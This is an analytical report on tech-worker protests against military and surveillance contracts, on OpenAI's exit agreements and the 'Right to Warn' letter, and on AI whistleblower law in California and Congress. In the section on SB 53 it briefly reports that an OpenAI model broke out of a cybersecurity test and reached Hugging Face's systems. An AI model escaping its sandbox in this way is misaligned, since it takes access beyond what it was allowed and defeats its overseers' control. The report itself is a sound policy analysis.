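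A petition with 250 signatures may understate the dissent in a company, because people who think they are nearly alone are less likely to sign. In the same survey, 30 per cent of final-year students and graduates were concerned or strongly concerned about military use of their labour, but respondents guessed that only 17 per cent of their field felt that way. Still, the undercount would have to be enormous for the HoloLens signers to have represented a majority of employees.

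### The claim to refuse and the claim to decide

The HoloLens letter contains a refusal and a demand, which are easy to confuse. The refusal, "We refuse to create technology for warfare and oppression," concerns the signers' own labour. The demand that Microsoft cancel the contract and give up weapons work would also bind the thousands of colleagues who had no objection.

Appeals to democracy do little to weaken an employee's claim to a right to refuse military work. If an engineer will not work on a headset, the Army can still buy it from someone else, and elected officials keep every power they had before. Even countries that conscript soldiers often accommodate conscientious objectors. An objector also does not need a majority of colleagues to agree. Microsoft accepted most of this when it offered transfers, so the argument over refusal was about whether the offer had any practical value.

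The signers had a good answer to this. Many HoloLens engineers had done their work before the Army contract existed and believed they were helping architects design buildings or surgeons learn to operate. They could not ask to leave a military project that nobody had told them about, and a transfer in 2019 would not undo what they had already built. The surveys suggest that this ignorance is common. Only 17 per cent of the AI professionals surveyed by Aiken and colleagues always knew who was funding their projects. In their student survey, Abdalla and colleagues found 12 people who worried about military work but had applied to companies that did it, and six of them were unaware of the examples they were shown.

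Workers who joined for other purposes have a strong claim to be told what their work is for and to move without penalty, but a weaker claim to control what they have already made. The company paid for that work and usually owns it, and people who design truck engines do not normally expect a say over whether an army buys the trucks.

The claim to decide for the company is harder to defend, though Nadella's principle does not refute it. Elected governments decide what their armed forces may use, but in ordinary procurement they do not decide who must sell to them. Google broke no law by staying out of JEDI. If a company is free to decline, the dispute is over who inside it should choose, and Nadella was no more elected than the engineers were. He answers to a board and shareholders, which is a good reason to give him the decision, but one based on company law, not democracy. The small number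 of signers counts against them here, because people who want to set policy for a whole company need some claim to speak for it. The demand for an outside ethics board partly meets this objection, since the board would take the decision away from both staff and managers, although voters would not have chosen it either.

The signers' side can also reply that the law lags behind the use of AI. Smith's own essay supports this, since it promises to seek new laws on AI, which would be unnecessary if the existing ones were adequate. Until such laws arrive, "elected institutions decide" may mean in practice that Pentagon officials decide under rules written for older weapons. This is a reason for a company to hold back some products for now, or to sell them with conditions. But it doesn't show that staff should set the conditions, and it applies better to a weapon that picks its own targets than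 to a headset on a soldier who must already obey the laws of war. AI professionals seem to look mainly to governments. Aiken and colleagues asked them who is responsible for limiting the harms of new AI technology. Nearly all of the 62 who answered said national governments were, and 91 per cent said companies were, while individual researchers and managers came last.

If the appeal is to democracy, voters' views also matter, and on military questions they differ from those of technical staff. On a scale from 0 to 3, American adults rated their trust in the US military to develop AI in the public interest at 1.56 on average. Researchers working in the United States averaged 0.73 when Zhang and colleagues asked them a similar question. A company that followed its researchers' views could end up far from public opinion. Yet the public does not seem to want companies to give the military unrestricted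 access. In February 2026, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to lift its limits on military use, a poll of 1,976 adults in a memo from the think tank ITIF (2026) found that 53 per cent favoured letting AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29 per cent thought companies must give the military full access. Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that a plurality of registered voters sided with the companies. Both polls were about companies, so they support a firm's right to set limits more than its employees' right to impose them.

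The argument that refusal is not a veto depends on someone else being able to do the work. If a rival can easily take over, refusal leaves the government's choices intact but also changes very little. Refusal is powerful when nobody can take over, but it then begins to resemble the veto its critics describe. The Google organisers who hoped that workers across the industry would refuse were trying to leave the government without a substitute, so they needed to argue instead that citizens may use lawful economic pressure to change a policy, as they do in a boycott. The government can respond by paying more, building the system itself or changing the law, and under the Defense Production Act the president can order companies to accept defence contracts. Such an order might be unpopular. In the poll that ITIF published, 45 per cent opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply and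 35 per cent were in favour.

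## Disruption and outside pressure in the campaigns over Israeli contracts

The Microsoft employees who wrote letters about JEDI and HoloLens got nothing they asked for, and ignoring them did the company very little harm. Later organisers concluded that staff have to disrupt a company as well as petition it, and that they need allies outside it. Two campaigns have put this into practice. No Tech for Apartheid opposes a cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government. No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud platform, opposes that company's business with the Israeli military.

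The best evidence that disruption and outside pressure work is Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to disable some of the services that an Israeli intelligence unit was using. Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft engineer who helped start No Azure for Apartheid, called it validation that "direct action works, that escalation works", according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). An occupied office is harder for managers to ignore than a letter, and reporters will ask about it. The company cannot fire outsiders, and some of them, such as shareholders, have formal rights that employees lack. But Google's staff used the same methods, and Google kept its contract.

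### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies, in a $1.2 billion deal called Project Nimbus. The contract forbids either company to shut down its services in Israel or to deny them to particular government entities, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). The campaign therefore faced a harder task than the Maven organisers had. Google could leave Maven by letting an 18-month contract run out, whereas cutting off the Israeli defence ministry would apparently break the Nimbus contract.

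Google has said that its work with Israel is not directed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads". Yet the contract covers Israel's defence ministry and its security agency, according to *Google and Amazon* (2026), a post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Both statements could be true, since a defence ministry also has routine workloads such as payroll.

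Staff worked with outside groups from early on. Waging Nonviolence (2022) reported on rallies whose organisers wanted the companies to drop Nimbus, reject future defence contracts, fund relief for Palestinians and protect workers' free speech. At a Google Cloud conference in San Francisco, chained protesters took over a main walkway while Google workers and hundreds of local supporters rallied in the courtyard, according to MPower Change's *Google profits from apartheid*.

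### The sit-ins and dismissals at Google

In March 2024, Eddie Hatfield, a 23-year-old Google Cloud engineer, interrupted a talk by the head of Google's Israeli business and shouted that he refused to build technology that "powers genocide, apartheid, or surveillance". The speaker told the audience that a company with democratic values gives space to different opinions. Google fired Hatfield three days later, TIME reported in *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel*.

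On 16 April employees occupied Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, including the office of Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud. They livestreamed police arresting nine of them for trespassing, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Google fires 28 workers after protesting Israeli AI contract*. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 20 more the following week. The campaign put the total at about 50, which Google declined to confirm to National Review.

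Google said it fired the employees for physically impeding colleagues' work and keeping them out of company facilities, according to Axios' *Google fires 28 employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel* (2024). A spokesperson added that the protesters had made other employees feel threatened and unsafe, and that Google had checked and rechecked the involvement of everyone it dismissed. No Tech for Apartheid called the firings a "flagrant act of retaliation" and said that some of those fired had not directly taken part in the protest.

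The fired workers filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces American labour law. They sought reinstatement, back pay and a promise that Google would not retaliate against lawful collective protest, according to HR Dive. The law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but it less clearly covers protests over how a customer uses the product. This is presumably why the campaign claimed a right to protest about the "terms and conditions of our labor". Workers who occupy an office can also lose protection they would otherwise have.

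A sit-in disrupts production less than refusing a task does. The nine engineers who declined to build the air gap in 2018 withheld something Google needed to win contracts. The 2024 protesters held up their colleagues' work for about ten hours, until the police came. Their firing brought the campaign publicity but reduced some of its leverage, because they no longer had labour to withhold from Google. Working with outsiders was also a drawback, because it let Google attribute the protests to "organizations and people who largely don't work at Google".

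In May 2024, nearly 200 staff at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of the lab, signed a letter instead, TIME reported that August. They asked managers to investigate whether militaries and arms makers were using DeepMind's technology through Google Cloud, to end any such access, and to create a body that would prevent it in future. They had some reason to expect managers to listen. When DeepMind's founders sold the lab in 2014, Google agreed that no military would ever use the lab's technology, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

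Google met none of the letter's demands, though about the same share of the workforce had signed as in the Maven campaign. In February 2025 it instead dropped its pledge not to build weapons or surveillance tools. The organisers can fairly cite the letter as evidence that petitions alone fail. But the sit-ins a month before the letter had achieved no more, and about 50 people lost their jobs over them.

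Google has not changed course since. In April 2026 EFF wrote that neither Google nor Amazon had acted on the concerns it raised in late 2024. It said Amazon had ignored its letters, while Google had repeatedly promised a reply but sent nothing meaningful. Booth (2026) reported in The Guardian that the following month an AI engineer in Britain filed a legal claim alleging that Google had dismissed them for protesting. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over the company's current military contracts. Liguori had been using AI to make the electricity grid more efficient, and told Breese that she now thought of this as "building the nice face of the devil". Breese credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff, a change that may help future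 whistleblowers but does not affect Nimbus.

### A year of protest at Microsoft

No Azure for Apartheid began with a petition that Microsoft employees circulated internally in May 2024, according to Common Dreams. That October, Nasr organised a vigil on the company's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft fired him by phone the next day, he told In These Times (*AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*). The company told the Associated Press only that it had dismissed some individuals in accordance with internal policy.

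The protests became more disruptive in 2025. In February an Associated Press investigation, summarised by SecurityWeek, found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In April employees interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations. The company fired one of them for what it called misconduct designed to gain notoriety and cause maximum disruption. In May another engineer interrupted Satya Nadella's keynote at Build, the annual developers' conference, asking him to show "how Microsoft is killing Palestinians". Microsoft fired that engineer too.

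On 15 May 2025, Microsoft announced that it had responded to concerns from employees and the public by conducting an internal review and hiring an outside firm to establish more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Microsoft's cloud or AI services to target or harm people in Gaza. In the same statement, Microsoft conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

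### The investigation and the partial cut-off

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the American National Security Agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls. The project began after the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Until then, the unit's own servers had room for the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. With Azure it could aim to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200.

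Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft denied knowing that its customer was collecting civilians' calls, and said Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

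Nine days after the article appeared, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review. Protesters set up an encampment at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, the following week. Some later paddled kayaks past executives' waterfront homes, and a group held a sit-in at the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft fired four employees who had taken part in the protests. According to Reuters, the company said they had seriously breached its policies and that the demonstrations had created significant safety concerns.

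The company also asked the FBI for help tracking the protests and flagged internal emails containing words like "Gaza", according to a Bloomberg report cited in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The investor group argues that the dismissals and monitoring look retaliatory and may deter staff from reporting abuses. That worry is reasonable because the company's first review had missed an abuse.

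On 25 September Smith told employees that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) reports that the reviewers found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including records of Azure storage in the Netherlands. They used Microsoft's own business records and did not open the customer's files. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that the company told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken its standard terms of service, which forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

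### What moved Microsoft

Supporters of the campaign gave the workers most of the credit. Progressive International's *How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military* (2025) describes the cut-off as a direct concession won by "relentless" organising from within. But it also says that The Guardian's investigation prompted the decision, and the order of events supports this. A year of petitions and protests led to a review that cleared Microsoft. The review that found a breach began after The Guardian published its investigation and before the encampment or the sit-in in Smith's office, so those two protests may have hurried Microsoft but cannot have prompted the second review.

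Smith thanked The Guardian in his message and did not credit the protesters. This is only weak evidence that the protesters had no influence, since he was unlikely to praise people who had occupied his office a month earlier. He evidently thought the workforce needed an answer, because he wrote to the whole staff, acknowledged that many of them cared about the subject, and had already discussed it at an employee meeting.

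Staff may have contributed more by leaking than by disrupting. The journalists interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian obtained internal company documents. It is not publicly known whether any of the Microsoft sources belonged to No Azure for Apartheid. The protests certainly kept the subject in the news, and they could have encouraged the Microsoft sources to talk. If they did, the campaign helped Microsoft's critics get the evidence that the campaign's petitions had lacked.

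In July 2025, before the article appeared, 60 investors also asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who misuse AI. Together they held $80 million in shares of a company then worth nearly $4 trillion, so they could embarrass managers but not outvote them. A shareholder proposal on the subject won over 26 per cent of the vote that December. This was a much more serious sign of discontent, but it came more than two months after the cut-off.

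Microsoft also had legal reasons to act. It found that its Israeli subsidiary's activities had exposed it to possible prosecution in Europe, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a comparison of three technology companies by the Institute for Human Rights and Business. Israel's justice ministry had already warned in 2022 that European laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

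The breach of the terms of service probably shaped the form of Microsoft's decision more than anything else. Microsoft could apply a rule that Smith said it had applied in every country for more than two decades, without passing judgement on the war. Smith presented this as ordinary business, writing that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" and that every company decides what to offer its customers. The decision still had a financial cost, because in 2023 Microsoft had expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

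Google's case makes it harder to credit disruption alone. Its staff also signed letters, interrupted a speech, occupied an executive's office and worked with outside groups, and Google fired far more protesters than Microsoft did. But Google's critics had no documented breach as specific as the one at Microsoft, where reporters could name the unit, the data and the country where the servers stood. Google's contract also reportedly ruled out the step Microsoft took. Two companies are too few to separate these causes, but the comparison suggests that disruption works best when someone can show that the employer is breaking its own rules and the employer is free to enforce them.

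### What Microsoft still supplies

Microsoft went on selling to the Israeli military. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, the company says it still provides the defence ministry with software, professional services, Azure, and AI services such as translation. It also continues its cybersecurity work with the Israeli government. Investor Advocates for Social Justice count at least 635 active subscriptions with the military. In Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, rights groups say Azure also supports a system for managing the Palestinian population registry and an app through which Palestinians apply for permits to work or travel.

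The surveillance may have moved to another provider. Up to 8,000 terabytes of data left the Dutch data centre soon after the August article and may have gone to Amazon, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment. Microsoft's summary also mentions reports that the ministry planned to transfer the data to a competitor. If Amazon did receive the data, it had already promised under Nimbus not to deny its services to particular parts of the Israeli government. Judged by whether the surveillance stopped, the campaign did worse than its supporters suggest, since Unit 8200 apparently lost a supplier but kept its recordings.

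The inquiry led to changes inside Microsoft. The company promised closer review of national security contracts before it signs them, periodic checks on whether customers follow its rules, and new guidance for employees who hold foreign security clearances. The head of the Israeli business and several other managers left. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that the inquiry had examined conflicting loyalties among employees in Tel Aviv, some of whom had served in Unit 8200. Staff can now report concerns about how customers use the company's technology through a dedicated channel, anonymously if they wish. The channel lets them raise the kind of warning that Nasr's colleagues had been shouting at conferences, but it does not give them a right to refuse the work.

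No Azure for Apartheid called the investigation a "sham" (HG, 2026, *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation*). The investor group complained more specifically that the summary sets no deadlines for the promised changes and does not say whether anyone used the surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza. The protesters returned to Build that month for the third year running, and a worker at one of Microsoft's Italian data centres resigned with an email to thousands of colleagues, as Domani's *La protesta pro Gaza di un lavoratore Microsoft* reported.

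The shareholders behind the 2025 proposal have filed it again with new allies, and the group now holds more than $300 million in Microsoft shares. The vote is due on 8 December 2026. The shareholders are asking for a report on whether Microsoft's human-rights checks work, so even a majority vote would not end any contract.

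## The right-to-warn letter and the view that insiders should inform the public

Microsoft's critics won a partial cut-off only after insiders had talked to journalists. That suggests employees may help a campaign more by sharing what they know than by withholding their work. The case is stronger at a frontier lab, because the lab can replace an engineer who leaves, but outsiders cannot easily find out how a model behaved in testing or whether managers overruled the people who tested it. People who take this view think staff should first secure the freedom to tell the public what they know.

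Speaking out has some practical advantages over refusing to work. One person with the right document may achieve more than a petition with thousands of signatures. People also keep what they know after they resign, although in AI that knowledge soon goes out of date. Its main weakness is that somebody else has to act on the information. Companies can also punish people for speaking out, and until May 2024 OpenAI threatened to take back equity its staff had already earned if they did so.

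### OpenAI's exit agreements

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, the agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or even admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

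Technology workers often accept a lower salary in return for equity, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay for work already done. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called this "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published leaked documents that made his account harder to believe. Altman's signature was on incorporation papers dated April 2023, and Gizmodo noted that other senior executives had also signed documents that put leavers' equity at risk. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed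 it only about a month earlier. But Vox had a separation letter, signed by Kwon, which told a leaver to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". A signature does not prove that an executive read every clause, but it is hard to see the terms as an oversight when the letters to leavers stated them so plainly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, left without signing. He put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He could not have known he would keep it. The law offered him little protection, and OpenAI backed down only because of press coverage.

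OpenAI backed down six days after Piper's article. On 23 May, it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not. It also released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The Maven protesters needed almost three months of petitions and resignations to win their concession from Google. But OpenAI gave up much less than Google, since it lost no contract and changed nothing about its models.

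### What the letter asked for

Twelve days later, on 4 June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven were former OpenAI employees and four were current ones. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI, so Nanda was the only current employee of either company to give his name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

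The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' capabilities and risks, but have only a weak duty to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else. They wrote that until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them publicly accountable. Whistleblower law gave these employees little help, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. In 2024, for example, an employee who thought a lab had tested a model too hastily usually could not cite a law the lab had broken.

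The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, or take away vested benefits because of such criticism. OpenAI would have had to drop its terms for future leavers and also release everyone who had already signed.
2. It would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation. An ordinary company hotline would not be enough, because outsiders must be able to receive the reports and staff must be able to check that nobody can trace them.
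3. It would let current and former staff discuss risks openly, including with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Managers would have to put up with an employee criticising the company's safety work in a newspaper.
4. It would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff would have to try it first, but until then they could go straight to the public.

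The fourth and last principle is the most demanding for a company. The letter does not specify who should judge whether a process was adequate, whether it failed and whether a secret concerned risk. A lab could reasonably fear that an employee would publish a model's weaknesses and help people exploit them. The signers accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, but under this principle an employee's judgement could override the company's.

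None of the letter's four principles would stop a lab from training or selling anything. The Maven signers wanted Google to leave a line of business, while the right-to-warn signers wanted a procedure for raising concerns, which a lab could adopt in full without slowing down. That made their demand easier to grant, but it also meant that even complete success would change AI development only if people outside the labs acted on what they learned.

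### The complaint that the letter revealed little

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published on the day of the letter, warned that readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence, but his only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer objected more broadly that signers of such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products or decisions, and have little to say about what safe development would look like.

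Platformer itself offered the obvious reply that the signers had agreed not to say more. By June, OpenAI had already released most former staff from non-disparagement agreements, but the letter complained mainly about confidentiality agreements, which forbid people to reveal what they learned at work. A former employee could therefore call the company reckless but could not publish the test results that might prove it.

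This explains the missing evidence well enough, but not why the letter said so little about safe development, since the signers could have described the tests a lab ought to run without revealing trade secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking, published a 165-page paper the same day on the path to superintelligence and its dangers, and Platformer preferred it to the letter. The signers may have deliberately limited the letter to procedure, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that staff should be free to discuss it.

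Later disclosures were more specific. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to hear them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which they accused of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Fortune, 2025). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times article from that month, which reported that staff had warned that OpenAI was supervising its model tests too loosely and that its leaders had dismissed the warnings to keep releases on schedule. This is the kind of claim Platformer had wanted, because it concerns particular decisions and outsiders can check it. It supports the view that lab staff know things the public would want to know, though it cannot show that the 2024 signers were withholding anything comparable.

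### What the letter caused and what merely came later

OpenAI released its former staff from non-disparagement agreements before the letter was published. It did so because of leaked documents and press coverage, though the release is sometimes listed among the letter's results.

The letter's connection to the complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, is less clear. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI whistleblowers had accused the company of illegally discouraging staff from warning regulators. The whistleblowers relied on the commission's existing ban on obstructing people who want to report to it, so they did not need the new protections the letter called for. Their complaint concerned much the same agreements that Vox had exposed, and would probably have followed from those revelations even without the letter. Senator Chuck Grassley,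 an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman about the agreements that year.

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. His office's background note on the bill mentions his letter to Altman about restrictive agreements, a concern that again goes back to OpenAI's exit terms. But the bill also closes the gap that the 13 signers described, by protecting some reports of danger even when no law has been broken. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades, so the drafters did not need to get the idea from the signers. The signers' letter more plausibly helped by showing lawmakers that people at the labs wanted such a law. Two years after it appeared, Sayidali and colleagues still opened their case for the bill with Kokotajlo and the letter.

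California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also protects AI whistleblowers. The letter may have strengthened the case for the law, but California legislators were already working on AI safety. The state senate had passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, before the letter appeared.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and it extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The letter cannot have caused these rules, because the European Parliament approved the Act's text in March 2024, almost three months before the letter.

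### Whom the law protects in late 2026

The United States has no general whistleblower law. Federal employees can report serious dangers as well as crimes, but most private-sector protections cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. AI staff therefore depend mainly on state law, and most frontier labs are based in California. The table compares California's two layers of protection with the federal bill. It draws on the statute as published by FindLaw and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, and on *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI.

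| | Who can report | What they can report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Any employee | Violations of law, including SB 53 | Government agencies; managers or colleagues who can act on the report | Damages and court orders; state fines of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53's additional protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general; federal authorities; managers or colleagues who can act on the report | The same, with legal fees at the court's discretion |
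| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress; managers or colleagues who can act on the report | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |

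SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, nor would a cyberattack directed by a person, whatever its size. New York's law covers a serious danger to even one person.

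In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and told a government body. SB 53 covers autonomous cyberattacks, but the employee would also have needed good reason to expect dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage. That is a demanding standard for someone who has noticed a weak sandbox. The federal bill has no such threshold.

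It is also unclear which employees count as responsible for critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the definition could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The law leaves out contractors, although labs often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

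SB 53 probably helps more people through the duties it puts on companies. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false statements about those risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Because these duties are law, any employee can report a breach under California's general whistleblower law. This partly addresses the 13 signers' complaint that they had no illegality to report, since more conduct is now illegal.

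An employee who sues for retaliation must show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. These burdens of proof matter because the two sides usually disagree about motive. For example, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three employees fired in 2026 say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The state's own penalty of $10,000 is trivial for a large developer, which has annual revenue of more than $500 million.

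Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with their directors every quarter. This meets part of the letter's second principle. But the reports go only to the company, and LawAI notes that nothing explicitly stops managers from trying to work out who made them.

New York's general whistleblower law already covers reports of dangers even when no rule has been broken, and it extends to contractors. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

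The federal bill would be stronger than California's law in most respects, and no employment contract could waive its protections or force a worker into arbitration first. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them their best chance of a vote. In mid-October the National Whistleblower Center was still urging Congress to pass the original bill. A separate bill on reprisals against defence contractors' staff has advanced further in Congress. The Senate passed it in May without objection, according to the Congressional Record (2026), and Newsroom America reported that it was on the House's floor list for 30 November. It could help staff at labs that work for the Pentagon, but it is not specifically about AI.

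Supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act have found several gaps in it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, worry most about the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. The bill also leaves out researchers at independent organisations that test a lab's models but are not its contractors. It does not mention equity, which for senior staff may be worth far more than the doubled wages the bill offers, or visas, which an employer can use to threaten foreign staff. Nor does it protect people who refuse an order they believe to be illegal. An engineer fired for reporting a dangerous project to Congress would have a claim, but one fired for refusing to work on it might not.

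Neither California's law nor the federal bill explicitly protects someone who goes to the public. If the bill had been in force in 2024, Kokotajlo could have safely warned a senator, but not a newspaper. The European directive protects public disclosure in some circumstances, for instance when officials have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. This protection is close to the letter's fourth principle, but it mainly helps people who work in Europe.

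### Whether the law lasts longer than a promise

Google dropped its pledge on weapons less than seven years after making it, and nobody outside the company could prevent that. OpenAI's promise about vested equity is probably safer for the people who received it in writing, since they could show the message to a court. But the promise came from company policy, and future employees depend on the terms OpenAI chooses to offer. Staff at other companies have to win the same concession for themselves, as the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori helped to do at Google.

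A company cannot withdraw from SB 53 in this way, but it can weaken some of what the law enforces. A large developer must follow its published safety framework, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes a justification. Employees can report a company for violating its framework, but not for weakening the framework and explaining why. The state legislature can also amend the law, and Congress can override it.

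Even if the protection lasts, it may not achieve much. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law, and the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change course. The public may never see those reports. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concluded that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that later that month, more than two years after the right-to-warn letter, 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman seeking a promise that OpenAI would protect its whistleblowers.

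## The 2026 Pentagon contracts and the attempt to hold one line across rival companies

Warning the public about a project does not stop a rival from taking it over. More than a dozen defence firms offered to replace Google on Maven, and Unit 8200 may have moved its recordings from Microsoft to Amazon. Some organisers therefore want staff to refuse across a whole industry, so that a customer refused by one company cannot turn to another. Frontier labs seemed a good place to try this, because few companies can train the most capable models. In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI tried it in support of their competitor Anthropic, whose executives were resisting a demand from the Pentagon.

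Whether the plan can work depends on how much a company loses by being the only one to sign. Suppose a contract is worth $200 million in profit, which two companies would split if both signed. A company that signs alone loses $250 million, because angry staff and customers can move to the rival that refused. If both sign, staff and customers have no better rival to move to, and each company loses only $50 million. A company that expects its rival to refuse will then refuse too, since signing would leave it $50 million worse off. If it expects its rival to sign, it will also sign, and gain $50 million. Staff could then help just by showing each company that the other means to refuse. But if signing alone also cost only $50 million, news of a rival's refusal would make the contract more tempting, because the company could earn the full $200 million from it.

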